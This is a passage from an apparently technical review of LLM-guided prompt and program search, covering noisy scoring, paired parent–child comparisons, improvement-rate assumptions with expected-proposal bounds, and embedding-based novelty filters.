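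Drawing a new set of questions for each comparison removes the incumbent's inherited advantage, but Hu and Tang tried it in only one setting, with three runs, and the final result was no better. Their data are stronger evidence for larger pools than for redrawing, though larger pools improved true accuracy on only some of the tasks.

Scores can also drift when a provider updates the model behind the agent or the judge, or when the machine becomes busier. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, had an LLM write programs for packing items into bins, with a 60-second limit per evaluation. When Li later re-ran 504 failed programs on a different machine, 130 produced valid scores. A running average gives old and new scores equal weight, so a candidate tested mostly under easier conditions keeps an advantage until enough new scores dilute it. If a judge starts scoring 0.1 lower after a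 candidate's fiftieth evaluation, the candidate's average is still 0.05 too high after the hundredth.

Scoring candidates on different tasks creates the same unfairness within a single search. In *Feedback Over Form*, the evolutionary search tested all pipelines of one generation on the same 25 programming problems, so each problem was worth four percentage points, and changed the problems between generations. The best pipeline from one search solved 22 of its 25 problems and the best from another solved 21, but on the full benchmark of 164 problems the first solved 93.8 on average and the second 98.2, a difference of about one standard deviation.

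### Testing parent and child on the same tasks

To decide whether a child is better than its parent, it helps to run both on the same tasks. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(child) + Var(parent) − 2 Cov(child, parent),

and shared tasks make the covariance positive, because a hard task lowers both scores. With passes and fails, tasks on which the two agree contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose the child passes 10% of tasks that the parent fails and fails 5% that the parent passes, which lifts the pass rate from 60% to 65%. The variance of the difference is about 0.15 per shared task, against 0.47 if each runs on its own tasks. To measure the five-point gain with a standard error of five points takes 59 tasks each when they share them and 187 each when they don't.

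These figures are realistic. In Hu and Tang's runs, the variance per shared question ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. In Li's bin-packing searches, the difference between parent and child had a standard deviation per instance of 0.0062 when both were evaluated on the same instances and 0.0116 when they were not. Without shared instances, the same precision would therefore take about three and a half times as many evaluations.

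Ren and colleagues' search also tests parents and children on the same tasks, but the UCB score uses only each candidate's average, not the pairing. After a few rounds, the stored candidates' averages also come from different mixtures of tasks. The guarantee still holds, but the bonus has to cover variation in task difficulty that a paired comparison would have removed.

Sharing a minibatch can also inflate the child's first score. The LLM optimiser has just read transcripts of the parent's failures on those tasks, and may have written a rule that fixes them and little else. The child's score on them is then too high on average, which breaks the condition that noise be centred. Testing the child on later minibatches reduces this error in proportion to 1/T, but the full error remains if the search never re-tests the child.

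### Pooling, redrawing or keeping the first score

Search methods treat repeated scores in three ways, and each leaves a different error in the comparison.

| Treatment | What the search compares | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Averages of all scores so far | Shrinks as 1/√T for each candidate |
| Redraw | New scores of parent and child, with the old ones thrown away | Stays the same size at every comparison |
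| Keep the first | One stored score per candidate | Stays for good, and selection favours scores that are too high |

Only pooling evaluations fits the theory of UCB, and both versions of Ren and colleagues' method pool them. GEPA draws new evaluations when it decides whether to accept a child, running both parent and child on a new minibatch. Program databases such as the one in FunSearch, an early LLM-guided search over programs, keep each program's first score.

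Scores in *Feedback Over Form* dropped 5–7% on re-testing, which shows how misleading a single score can be. On the full benchmark, the counts for four configurations fell from 82 to 76.6, from 101 to 93.6, from 99 to 94.0 and from 106 to 98.2 problems. The paper's explanation, that the search selects lucky pipelines, can't be the whole explanation, because the configuration that fell from 82 to 76.6 was a single model that no search had selected. All four single runs were also about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above their averages, which is a lot for chance alone. The advice to average three to five runs per candidate holds either way.

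Li compared redrawing scores with keeping each program's first score in an exploratory bin-packing search. When first scores were kept and each used one instance, the final program's stored score was too high by 0.015, three times the gain in true quality from using 64 instances instead of one. With 64 instances, the inflation was 0.0015. The inflated one-instance scores also halted the search, and no new program beat the stored score in the second half of those runs. The search that redrew scores accepted about eight new programs per run over the same period.

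Despite this, the two methods produced programs of similar true quality for the same number of evaluations. In Li's simulations, keeping the first score worked better at every budget, because a threshold that only rises is at least hard for bad candidates to pass. Li suggests that this advantage disappeared in the real searches because the stored score and the child's score come from different instances, so the comparison lacks the benefit of shared tasks. Li did not test that explanation directly or include a comparison with pooling.

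### Noise as a temperature

A search that redraws scores never becomes more certain about its current candidate. A worse child eventually replaces it by getting a lucky score, so gains and losses should balance at some level of quality. Li derived a formula for that level.

Let the LLM rewrite a program over and over while the search accepts every rewrite. The programs it visits then have some long-run distribution of quality. If the search instead accepts a child only when it beats its parent on a fresh minibatch, the theory predicts the same distribution with each program's probability multiplied by exp(β × true value) and rescaled to add up to one. The strength of selection is

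β(m) = (4/√(2π)) × √m / τ ≈ 1.596 √m / τ,

where m is the minibatch size and τ is the standard deviation of the difference between parent and child on one shared task. In physics, β would be the inverse of a temperature, so noisier scores correspond to a hotter system that settles less firmly on good states.

The formula comes from considering nearly equal candidates. A child that is better by a small Δ wins with probability about 1/2 + Δ√m/(τ√(2π)). The odds of moving up rather than down between the two are then roughly exp(βΔ). For prompts that disagree on 10% of tasks, τ is about 0.32. With ten tasks per minibatch, β is 16, and selection favours a prompt that is ten points better by a factor of about 5. With forty tasks, β doubles and the factor is about 24.

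This derivation assumes that changes are small, that noise is roughly normal with a similar τ throughout, and that rewriting is reversible, meaning that without selection it would go from any program to another as often as it goes back. Nobody knows whether LLM rewriting is reversible, so Li tested the prediction empirically. Li made each prediction using only data from rewriting without selection and registered it before the search began. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the candidates, with instructions to improve the program freely, make one small edit, or write something new. Most searches ran for 150 steps with minibatches of 1, 4, 16 and 64.

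| Registered question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do searches reach the predicted level? | Failed. On bin packing, all 16 cases with the two editing instructions ended below it, and 7 of 8 with the rewrite instruction ended above it. |
| Does the error depend on how strongly a child's quality follows its parent's? | The direction held in two new settings. The predicted size passed as registered, but in one setting it failed after a correction for shared proposals. |
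| Do the searches merely need more steps? | Rejected in all four cases that started from a good program and ran for 300 steps. Runs from the ordinary start were mostly inconclusive. |
| Do good programs found by search lose more quality than equally good ones found without selection? | Inconclusive over the first 50 steps, yes over steps 100–150, and narrowly yes over steps 250–300. |
| Does the pattern from bin packing carry over to prompts? | Failed. The direction was the opposite. |

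In the prompt test, the candidates were instructions for counting letters in lists of words. With four tasks per minibatch, the formula predicted accuracies of 47% and 67% in the two settings, but the searches reached 76% and 78%. Li's explanation after the fact is that the rewriting runs used for the small-edit prediction were still getting worse when the sample was taken. The best prompt in that sample scored 73%, so the prediction, a reweighted average of the sample, could not exceed 73%.

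Larger minibatches led to better programs in six of the seven settings, but any theory of selection under noise predicts that. The formula therefore helps explain why a search that redraws scores can stop improving, but it is a poor predictor of where the search will stop. Its premise no longer holds when the search pools each candidate's evaluations. A pooled average of T evaluations is about as precise as a fresh minibatch of T tasks, so the temperature falls over time for candidates that the search keeps re-testing.

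### A batch is also what the LLM optimiser reads

Minibatch size affects the precision of the scores. In many systems it also determines how many transcripts the LLM optimiser sees before it writes the next candidate, an effect that σ/√m does not measure.

Nie and colleagues tested an LLM optimiser on eight tasks from BigBench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. At each update, the optimiser read one, three or five examples, then revised a prompt and the code that extracts the answer. The number of updates was the same in each case. On unused questions, one example per update gave the best accuracy on three tasks, three examples on three others and five on the remaining two. Larger batches often improved validation accuracy faster at first but then levelled off, despite using up to five times as many examples. With only three runs per setting and standard errors as large as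 15 points, several of these rankings could be chance, but the results show no sign that more examples reliably help.

They then let an LLM rewrite the code that runs a terminal agent, showing it 1, 5 or 35 tasks at a time. With the other settings fixed at their reference values, the score ranged from 47% to 80% and was highest with 5 tasks at a time. Each score came from 15 test tasks, so the score of a candidate with a true pass rate of 50% would have a standard deviation of 13 points from chance alone.

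More tasks also leave less room for detail, because all the transcripts have to fit into the LLM optimiser's context window. Nie and colleagues approximate the space needed as

code length + number of tasks × (task description + steps shown × length of a step).

They derived a rule for how many steps to show from the terminal tasks, adjusted it for the longer transcripts of a software engineering benchmark, and filled the remaining space with tasks. At each of five context sizes, the result was within 0.8 percentage points of the best of three configurations they tried. The rule worked less well when carried from the software engineering benchmark to the terminal tasks, and at one context size it scored 44% where another configuration reached 63%. A search can separate the number of tasks scored from the number shown by scoring a candidate on many tasks and giving the LLM optimiser only some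 of the transcripts.

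## How often the LLM optimiser must improve on a candidate

Even with perfectly accurate scores, a search can't improve on its first prompt if the LLM optimiser can't write a better one. Ren and colleagues therefore assume that the optimiser has at least a fixed chance of making a sizeable improvement on any candidate whose value is not already close to the best attainable.

### The strict-improvement assumption

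All true values lie between 0 and a ceiling B. The assumption is that there are a step γ > 0 and a success probability δ0 between 0 and 1 such that, for every candidate θ with μ(θ) ≤ B − γ,

probability that μ(θ′) > μ(θ) + γ is at least δ0.

Here θ′ is the candidate the LLM optimiser proposes when the search selects θ. A proposal that gains more than γ is a *strict improvement*. A candidate within γ of the ceiling is *near-optimal*, and the assumption does not require the optimiser to improve on it.

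Suppose B = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ0 = 0.2. If a prompt has a true pass rate of 50%, at least one proposal in five must have a true pass rate above 60%, and the other four can be arbitrarily bad. A rewrite with a true pass rate of 58% doesn't count, and neither does one that scores above 60% only because of evaluation noise.

The assumption covers every candidate the search might pick, so δ0 is a worst-case success rate, not an average. For example, an optimiser might improve half of all prompts with probability 0.4 each and never improve the other half. Its average success rate is 20%, but no positive δ0 satisfies the assumption. A search that always builds on its best prompt gets stuck once that prompt is one the optimiser never improves.

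The chance must also stay at δ0 after any number of failures, because the proofs rely on multiplying failure probabilities. With δ0 = 0.2, for example, twenty proposals all fail with probability at most 0.8^20, or about 1%. This calculation is wrong if the LLM keeps making the same mistake, which Ren and colleagues mention as a known problem in generative optimisation. At a sampling temperature of zero, an LLM always picks the most likely next word, so it writes essentially the same proposal if it reads the same transcripts. Further attempts help only if something varies between them, such as the tasks in the minibatch or the LLM's choice of words.

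The assumption also rules out plateaus, where better candidates exist but no single proposal gains more than γ. Suppose the shop agent fails at exchanges because its prompt lacks two rules, one about checking the stock and one about asking for a payment method, and adding either rule alone changes nothing. If the LLM includes each rule independently with probability 0.1, it includes both in 1% of proposals. A person might add the first rule, see no change, and keep it while trying the second, but under the assumption only the 1% of proposals that add both rules count as improvements.

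*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt optimiser on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. The search kept four prompts and asked for several new versions of each at every step. When it kept only the four highest scorers, the score stayed near 21% for all 13 steps. When it reserved at least one of the four places for a prompt with a different parent, the score passed 92% by the fourth step. With at least three new versions per prompt, the first search made roughly 150 proposals without real progress, which would happen only about one time in twenty if each proposal had even a 2% chance of success. Much better prompts existed, but the search apparently could not reach them from the prompts it had kept. Reserving places made far less difference on other tasks.

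Acharya and colleagues' convergence analysis makes a similar assumption about the proposer, which they say they cannot prove for an LLM. If the assumption fails, their search stalls but does not get worse. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that their own assumption "may not always be realistic".

### What the ceiling means

For a pass rate, the assumption fails if B is set to 1, the top of the scale, and no candidate comes close to 1. Suppose the best attainable pass rate is 80%, because two of the ten tasks need a tool that the agent lacks. With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, a prompt at 75% is below B − γ, so at least a fifth of the proposals made from it would have to pass more than 85% of the time, and no such prompt exists. In general, the assumption fails for every candidate with a value between 0.8 − γ and 1 − γ, which for γ = 0.1 includes everything from 0.7 up to the best attainable 0.8.

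The assumption can hold if B is 0.8, in which case near-optimal means above 0.7. B must therefore be a value that this LLM optimiser can reach or at least approach. An excellent prompt that a human expert could write but the LLM never would must not raise B. One way to ensure this is to define B as the highest value among the candidates that the optimiser could produce in some sequence of proposals.

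Nobody knows this value in advance. The best prompt in the shop experiment passed 57.5% of its runs on the ten training tasks. That is near-optimal if the optimiser could eventually have reached only 60%, but not if it could have reached 95%. A search that has stopped improving may have reached the best score it can or stalled far below it, and the scores can look the same in both cases.

Ren and colleagues' statement of the condition also contains a small error. For a candidate worth exactly B − γ, it requires a proposal worth more than B, which cannot exist. Replacing "at most B − γ" with "less than B − γ" removes the contradiction, but the condition is still very demanding just below the boundary. With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, a fifth of the proposals from a prompt worth 0.899 would have to be worth more than 0.999. Counting any near-optimal proposal as a success, even if it gains less than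 γ, would be more realistic. The theorem for noiseless scores below would still hold, but the proof for noisy scores would need adjusting because it relies on a clear gap between the old candidate and the new one.

### One optimiser fits many pairs of γ and δ0

The UCB score uses only σ and n, so you don't need to choose γ or δ0 to run the search, and the guarantee holds for every pair that fits the optimiser. From any candidate, large gains are rarer than small ones, so a larger γ usually comes with a smaller δ0. The table shows three pairs that might fit the same optimiser, with B = 1. The number of steps is N = B/γ, and the noiseless theorem bounds the expected number of proposals by N/δ0.

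| γ | δ0 | N | N/δ0 | Near-optimal means above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 20 | 67 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 5 | 100 | 0.80 |

The middle pair gives the lowest bound, because small steps require many successes and large ones are rare. But γ also determines how close to the ceiling the search is guaranteed to get. To come within 0.05 of it, the optimiser must keep improving candidates worth up to 0.95, which may have few faults left to fix. So a smaller γ can mean a smaller δ0. If prompts worth 0.93 are so hard to improve that only 2% of proposals gain more than 0.05, δ0 in the first row drops from 0.30 to 0.02 and the bound rises to 1,000.

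A small γ raises the bound more when scores are noisy, because noise adds a second term, proportional to 1/γ², for telling candidates apart. The value of δ0 affects only how long it takes for better proposals to appear.

### Building on the latest proposal or on the best so far

In their second theorem, Ren and colleagues use the assumption to compare two ways of running a search when scores have no noise. One always gives the LLM optimiser its latest proposal to revise, and the other always gives it the best candidate so far. Take N = B/γ to be a whole number.

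If the search builds on the best so far, its best value never falls. Each strict improvement raises it by more than γ, so N improvements are always enough to reach a near-optimal candidate. (N − 1 would do, since they already bring the value above B − γ.) The average wait for each improvement is at most 1/δ0 proposals, so

expected number of proposals ≤ N/δ0.

If the search builds on its latest proposal, a failure can undo earlier gains. The assumption puts no limit on how bad a failed proposal is, so in the worst case every failure sends the value back to 0, and the search needs N successes in a row. Let E(k) be the expected number of proposals needed for k successes in a row. The search must first achieve k − 1 in a row and then make one more proposal. With probability 1 − δ0 this proposal fails and the count starts again from zero, so

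E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − δ0) × E(k), which gives E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/δ0.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to

E(N) = 1/δ0 + 1/δ0² + … + 1/δ0^N = (δ0^(−N) − 1)/(1 − δ0).

With N = 10 and δ0 = 0.2, one success takes 5 proposals on average, two in a row take 30, three in a row take 155, and ten in a row take about 12.2 million. Building on the best candidate so far takes at most 50 proposals on average.

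The first figure is so large because every failure loses all progress. Real failures are often milder, since a rewrite of a good prompt usually keeps much of its text. The next table shows how much the severity of failures matters for an optimiser that gains one step in 20% of its proposals and must climb ten steps.

| What the other 80% of proposals do | Expected proposals when building on the latest |
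|---|---|
| All leave the value unchanged | 50 |
| One in eight loses one step, the rest change nothing | 90 |
| One in four loses one step, the rest change nothing | 275 |
| All lose one step | 2.3 million |
| All lose everything | 12.2 million |

Building on the best so far takes 50 proposals in every row. Its advantage over building on the latest proposal is modest when losses are rarer than gains and very large when losses are much more common. If values have no lower limit, for example because the score subtracts a penalty for each error, one terrible proposal can lower the value by more than N successes can restore. The expected time for building on the latest proposal can then be infinite. The bound for building on the best so far keeps its form, with N counted from the value of the starting candidate.

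*On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) gives a similar result for an LLM that proposes settings for a communications network. The search reaches an optimal setting with probability 1 and stays there if the LLM reads the best settings found so far, but it can move away from the optimum again if the LLM reads the most recent ones instead.

Both results depend on knowing which candidate is best, which is hard when scores are noisy. The advantage also depends on the assumption that the best candidate can be improved, but in the BIG-Bench Hard example, the search got stuck when it kept only its best prompts.

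### Measured improvement rates

Two groups have recorded how LLM optimisers progress from one proposal to the next. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 LLMs on eight tasks in route planning, prompt writing, equation fitting and bin packing. Each run lasted 30 generations, and the data include about 72,000 candidates. For each model and task, they calculated a *local refinement rate*, the share of valid proposals that were strictly better than the parents the LLM had read.

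This rate predicted the final result better than the LLM's ability to solve the task without search. In a regression that included both measures and the size of the edits, a refinement rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a final result about half a standard deviation better. The effect of unaided ability was much smaller and not statistically significant. Mistral-24B-Instruct averaged 42.8 unaided, on a scale normalised across tasks, and 81.6 after the search, the best final result of the 15 models. GPT-4o started higher, at 53.3, but ended at 77.4.

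Zhang and colleagues also tested the link experimentally by replacing a growing share of a good refiner's proposals with those of a weaker refiner of similar unaided ability. Results got steadily worse on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently worse on prompts for summarising dialogues. They point out that swapping models changes more than the refinement rate, but together these results are good evidence that the chance of improving on a parent is a useful measure of an LLM optimiser.

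The refinement rate is higher than δ0, the success probability in the theorem, because it counts gains of any size, averages over the parents that the search happened to choose, and leaves out invalid proposals. An optimiser with a refinement rate of 30% could have a δ0 of 20%, 1% or zero, depending on how large its gains are and how well it does on the most difficult parents.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs of four program-search systems on 16 mathematics and programming tasks, with 100 iterations per run. One system, GEPA, accepts a new program only if it scores better than its parent. It accepted 429 of its 2,137 programs, or about a fifth, which is a rough estimate of how often the LLM improves on a candidate by any amount.

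Few of the proposals in these runs contributed to the final result. The chain of parents from a run's best program back to its starting program had a median length of six on the mathematics tasks and four on the programming tasks. Even if every link was a strict improvement, that is four to six improvements in about a hundred proposals. The systems did not always build on their best program, so the success rate when they did may have been higher.

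The most direct way to measure δ0 is to give the LLM optimiser the same input many times and count the strict improvements. Pelleriti and colleagues did something close to this. They took 36 cases where a search had found a new best program and ran the original input ten more times in each. The LLM almost never wrote the same program again, and the median replay reached 76% of the original score, so the breakthroughs were partly luck.

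These replays can't give a value for δ0, because the researchers chose inputs that had already led to a success and compared the results with the successful child instead of the parent. Estimating δ0 would require replays from candidates chosen regardless of what came next, including those where searches got stuck. It would also take many replays, because an optimiser with a 2% success probability has about a 5% chance of failing 150 times in a row.

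### Whether improvement gets harder

All three groups that tracked progress over time found that most of it came early. In Zhang and colleagues' data, new best candidates became less frequent in later generations, and the generation number had a larger effect than any of their measures of novelty or diversity. Acharya and colleagues' best prompts gained most in the first two steps. Pelleriti and colleagues call the usual course of a run "jackpot-then-flat".

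A slowdown does not contradict the assumption if the search is already near-optimal, or if the success probability has fallen but is still at least δ0. In some of the mathematics runs, though, the search had clearly stalled too early. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of these runs and tuned only their numerical constants, using Bayesian optimisation, a method suited to tuning a few numbers in few trials. With 24 evaluations each, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the best score from the whole LLM-driven run. The median difference was only 0.025, but on one geometry task the LLM-driven run ended at 0.521, while a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886 once its constants were tuned.

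The same runs also give a reason to doubt that the success probability stays constant across attempts. About 30% of the lines of code the LLMs added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. An optimiser that increasingly returns to ideas it has dropped probably has a smaller chance of success on its hundredth attempt than on its first.

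The bound for building on the best candidate so far is easy to adapt if the success probability depends on the candidate's value. If it is δ(i) at step i, the average wait at that step is at most 1/δ(i), and the total is

expected number of proposals ≤ 1/δ(1) + 1/δ(2) + … + 1/δ(N).

*Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) uses this approach, with a separate success probability for each level of quality. Suppose this probability falls evenly over ten steps, from 40% at the first to 4% at the last. The sum is about 73 proposals, including 25 for the last step. Using the lowest probability for every step would give 250, and using the average of 22% would give 45. If the probability instead halves at each step, starting from 40%, the sum is about 2,560, half of it for the last step.

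A success rate measured early in a search is therefore a poor predictor of how long the whole search will take, because the hardest steps take most of the time and a search that stops early never reaches them.

### How feedback changes the rate

The success probability depends on what the LLM optimiser reads as well as on the candidate. Some of the slowdown may come from the feedback, because better candidates produce fewer failures to learn from. Suppose the LLM can improve a prompt only if it reads at least one failed conversation. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, it read the results of two tasks per prompt and round. A prompt that passes half the time fails at least one of the two tasks with probability 75%, while a prompt that passes 90% of the time does so with probability 19%. Even if every failure were equally easy to fix, the chance of improvement would fall by a factor of about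 four. With ten tasks per round, the better prompt would fail at least one 65% of the time.

Besides making a good candidate's average more accurate, re-testing therefore produces new failures for the optimiser to work on. Ren and colleagues give this as one reason their method does well when feedback is noisy.

Direct comparisons suggest that feedback helps, though they don't measure δ0. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for dividing a mobile network's capacity between services. Every method had 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while searches that selected programs by score and asked the LLM to modify them kept improving. The searches supplied better starting points as well as feedback, so the improvement may not be due to feedback alone.

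Acharya and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. For the task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, they sampled up to 15 new prompts from the same starting prompt and kept the best one. Adding a written critique of the starting prompt's successes and failures raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the main evidence for a benefit is that the gain was positive for every number of prompts sampled. Without the critique, sampling more prompts made little difference.

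The chance of an improvement also depends on the type of change the LLM attempts. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, the most common edit was adjusting numerical constants. The edits most likely to raise the score were those that added or removed an external library, for which the odds of a gain were 3.6 times as high, though there were only 104 of these. Next were edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm, for which the odds were about 1.6 times as high. Asking the LLM for these types of change more often might raise its success rate, but these figures don't establish that, because the LLMs may have attempted them mainly where they were likely to work.

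Sampling temperature can also change the rate. Zhang and colleagues ran two Mistral models at eight temperatures from 0 to 1.3. On route planning, higher refinement rates were correlated with better final results, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. On equation fitting, the correlations were weaker and not statistically significant. They conclude that the refinement rate depends on the model, prompt and sampling settings together, so a rate measured in one setup may not hold for the same LLM in another.

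## Keeping the number of candidates in check

Every proposal the search stores is another candidate to evaluate, even if it is not an improvement. In a search with σ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, if the best prompt has passed 70 of 100 tasks, its UCB score is 0.70 + 0.26 = 0.96. A new prompt with a true value of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 2.63. If its average stays at 0.5, its score takes 33 evaluations to drop below 0.96, and even a prompt that fails every task takes eight.

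A search that stored every proposal would evaluate no candidate more than a few times. In the simplified loop that Ren and colleagues analyse, each selection produces a new candidate, which enters with one evaluation and therefore a UCB score of at least 2.63. A candidate with three evaluations scores at most 1 + 1.52 = 2.52, so some newcomer always outranks it. After 1,000 selections, the search would hold about a thousand candidates, none evaluated more than three times.

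Many of these candidates would also be nearly the same. Ren and colleagues point out that the search keeps selecting the same or similar candidates and that its minibatches overlap, so the LLM optimiser often receives almost the same input and proposes almost the same thing. *TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a program-search system that addresses this problem by asking the LLM for several distinct programs in one response. It explains that separate calls in similar contexts can return near-duplicates because no call includes the others' output. Checking for identical text would not help much, because the LLM almost never wrote exactly the same program twice in the replays by Pelleriti and colleagues.

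### The novelty filter

POLCA compares proposals by meaning instead. An embedding model turns a text into a list of d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two candidates is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points. After each round of proposals, the filter works as follows:

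1. Embed every new proposal.
2. For each one, find the distance to the nearest stored candidate.
3. Take the proposal for which this distance is largest. If it is more than ε, store the proposal. If not, discard all the remaining proposals and stop.
4. Update the distances, counting the newly stored proposal, and go back to step 3.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the LLM optimiser has proposed four new versions of the shop agent's prompt. The table shows each proposal's distance to the nearest stored candidate.

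| Proposal | At the start | After storing A | After storing C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds a rule about checking an order's status | 0.25 | – | – | Stored first |
| B: adds the same rule in other words | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Discarded |
| C: adds a rule about payment methods | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | Stored second |
| D: changes one word of a stored prompt | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Discarded |

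B looks new until the filter stores A. The search then runs only A and C and spends no evaluations on B and D.

The filter doesn't use scores, so noisy evaluations can't affect which prompts it keeps, but it also can't select for quality. It keeps prompt A rather than prompt B only because A is farther from the prompts already stored. If B's wording works better, the search misses it.

At any time, any two stored candidates are more than ε apart, and every discarded proposal is within ε of a stored one. A set with these two properties is an ε-net.

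### How many candidates the filter can admit

Because stored candidates must keep their distance, only a limited number of them fit into a bounded space. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, as those of many embedding models do. Draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each stored candidate. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + ε/2. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the number of stored candidates is at most

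N_ε ≤ ((1 + ε/2) / (ε/2))^d = (1 + 2/ε)^d.

This proves that N_ε, the largest number of candidates the filter can ever admit, is finite, but the bound is too large to be useful. Text-embedding-004, one of the embedding models that Ren and colleagues used, has 768 dimensions. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 21^768, or about 10^1015.

Real proposals fill only a small part of this space. Prompts for one task are all about the same subject, and *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt search has few effective degrees of freedom, such as which instructions to include and how to arrange them. But even if the embeddings varied in only three dimensions, the bound would be 21³ = 9,261. A run of POLCA on the shop tasks lasted 100 rounds with up to five proposals each, so it could produce at most about 500 candidates, too few for the packing bound to be a real limit.

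The number of candidates the filter actually admits can replace N_ε in the noise term of the convergence theorem, and it is at most the number of proposals plus one. If the filter always admits 30% of proposals, a search with one proposal per selection stores about 300 candidates in 1,000 selections and 3,000 in 10,000. The average candidate then gets only three or four evaluations beyond its first, however long the search runs. The search benefits from a longer horizon only if the share of admitted proposals falls over time, and the packing argument doesn't establish when that will happen. This share is easy to record during a run.

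### When the filter discards an improvement

Two nearly identical texts can have very different values. Suppose a program crashes on every test because its loop runs one step too far, and changing "<=" to "<" fixes it. The program's true value rises from 0 to 1, but its embedding hardly changes, so the filter discards the working program as a duplicate of the broken one.

*Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) measured this kind of similarity on software patches and found that learned embeddings of buggy code and its corrected version were very close. As long as the broken program is stored, the filter can discard the same fix every time the LLM optimiser finds it. An optimiser can therefore have a high success probability δ0 while none of its successes reach the store.

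A filter that compares embeddings can also miss changes to long prompts, because an embedding model accepts only a limited amount of text. In an analysis by Zhu and colleagues, 13 of 96 prompts for one task exceeded the model's limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), and the researchers cut off the excess before embedding them. A filter that did the same would not detect a new rule added at the end of such a prompt.

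One remedy is to have another LLM judge whether a new program differs meaningfully from a similar stored one. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) does this when the cosine similarity of the two programs' embeddings exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.32, while a distance of ε = 0.1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.995. Thresholds for different embedding models are not strictly comparable, but a two-stage check can flag more programs because the LLM can still accept a flagged bug fix. The second stage requires an extra LLM call for each flagged program.

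POLCA has only the distance, so its guarantee needs a condition that rules out such jumps in value. Suppose there is a constant L such that for any two candidates θ and θ′,

|μ(θ) − μ(θ′)| ≤ L × distance(θ, θ′).

This is a Lipschitz condition, and L is the steepest rate at which values can change. When the filter discards a proposal, some stored candidate lies within ε of it and is worth at most Lε less. If the proposal was a strict improvement on its parent θ, that stored neighbour is worth more than

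μ(θ) + γ − Lε.

With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.2, the neighbour is more than 0.08 better than the parent, so the search already has most of the improvement. The neighbour can't be the parent, because a candidate within 0.1 of the parent could be at most 0.02 better. Lε must therefore be small compared with γ. At L = 1, the two are equal and the neighbour may be no better than the parent. If the bug fix moves the embedding by 0.01 and the value by 1, L is at least 100, and ε would have to be well below 0.001.

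Ren and colleagues informally describe the requirement as an embedding that contains useful information about the reward. Their theorem does not list the Lipschitz condition, although the proof relies on improvements being stored. In their experiments, they set ε to 0.1 for question-answering prompts and 0.02 for Lean and GPU programs. A smaller value for code makes sense because changing one character can stop a program from compiling.

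### Do similar candidates have similar values?

Zhu and colleagues measured how accuracy varies with embedding distance for prompts from their own searches. They collected the prompts that had ranked among the best at some point, 58 to 96 per task, and compared them in pairs. To the results they fitted the curve

half the average squared difference in accuracy = c₀ + c₁ × (1 − exp(−distance / a)),

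where the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A large a means that prompts stay similar in accuracy over long distances. On a task of labelling terms in financial reports, a was 0.66. It was only 0.17 for translating financial formulas into code and 0.18 for agent tasks in everyday apps, so accuracy there changed about four times as quickly with distance.

These curves give a rough idea of the accuracy differences that a filter with ε = 0.1 would ignore. For embeddings of length 1, this ε corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.005. Without the constant c₀, the curves imply that two prompts this close typically differ in accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points on the labelling task, 1.4 on the formulas and 1.7 on the app tasks. With γ = 0.1, such differences would be harmless.

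But the estimate is an average, while the condition concerns the worst case. The prompts also came only from the top of each search, which leaves out most rewrites that went wrong. Zhu and colleagues interpret c₀ as measurement noise, but it would also absorb any sudden jumps between nearly identical prompts, which are the cases that matter for the filter. They cite earlier work in which formatting changes alone caused large differences in accuracy.

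Smoothness is harder to defend for programs. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) mapped the values of LLM-written algorithms and found rugged landscapes with many local optima. On one control task, in which a car must build up momentum to leave a valley, most algorithms did badly and a few did very well. Almost none fell in between, so a search can get from the bad group to the good one only by a jump in score.

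Ren and colleagues went further and tried to predict scores from embeddings. They trained five simple regression models on the shop agent's prompts, then picked prompts by the highest, average or lowest of the five predictions. None of these methods did better than picking the prompt with the best average score. This suggests that embeddings are little help in judging which of two quite different prompts is better. The result is consistent with the smoothness condition, which only concerns close neighbours.

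### Bandits that refine where values are high

The Lipschitz condition comes from a branch of bandit theory in which arms are points in a space with a known distance, so trying one arm gives information about nearby arms. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), worst-case regret normally scales with the number of arms, but in this setting it depends on covering numbers, which count the small regions needed to cover the space.

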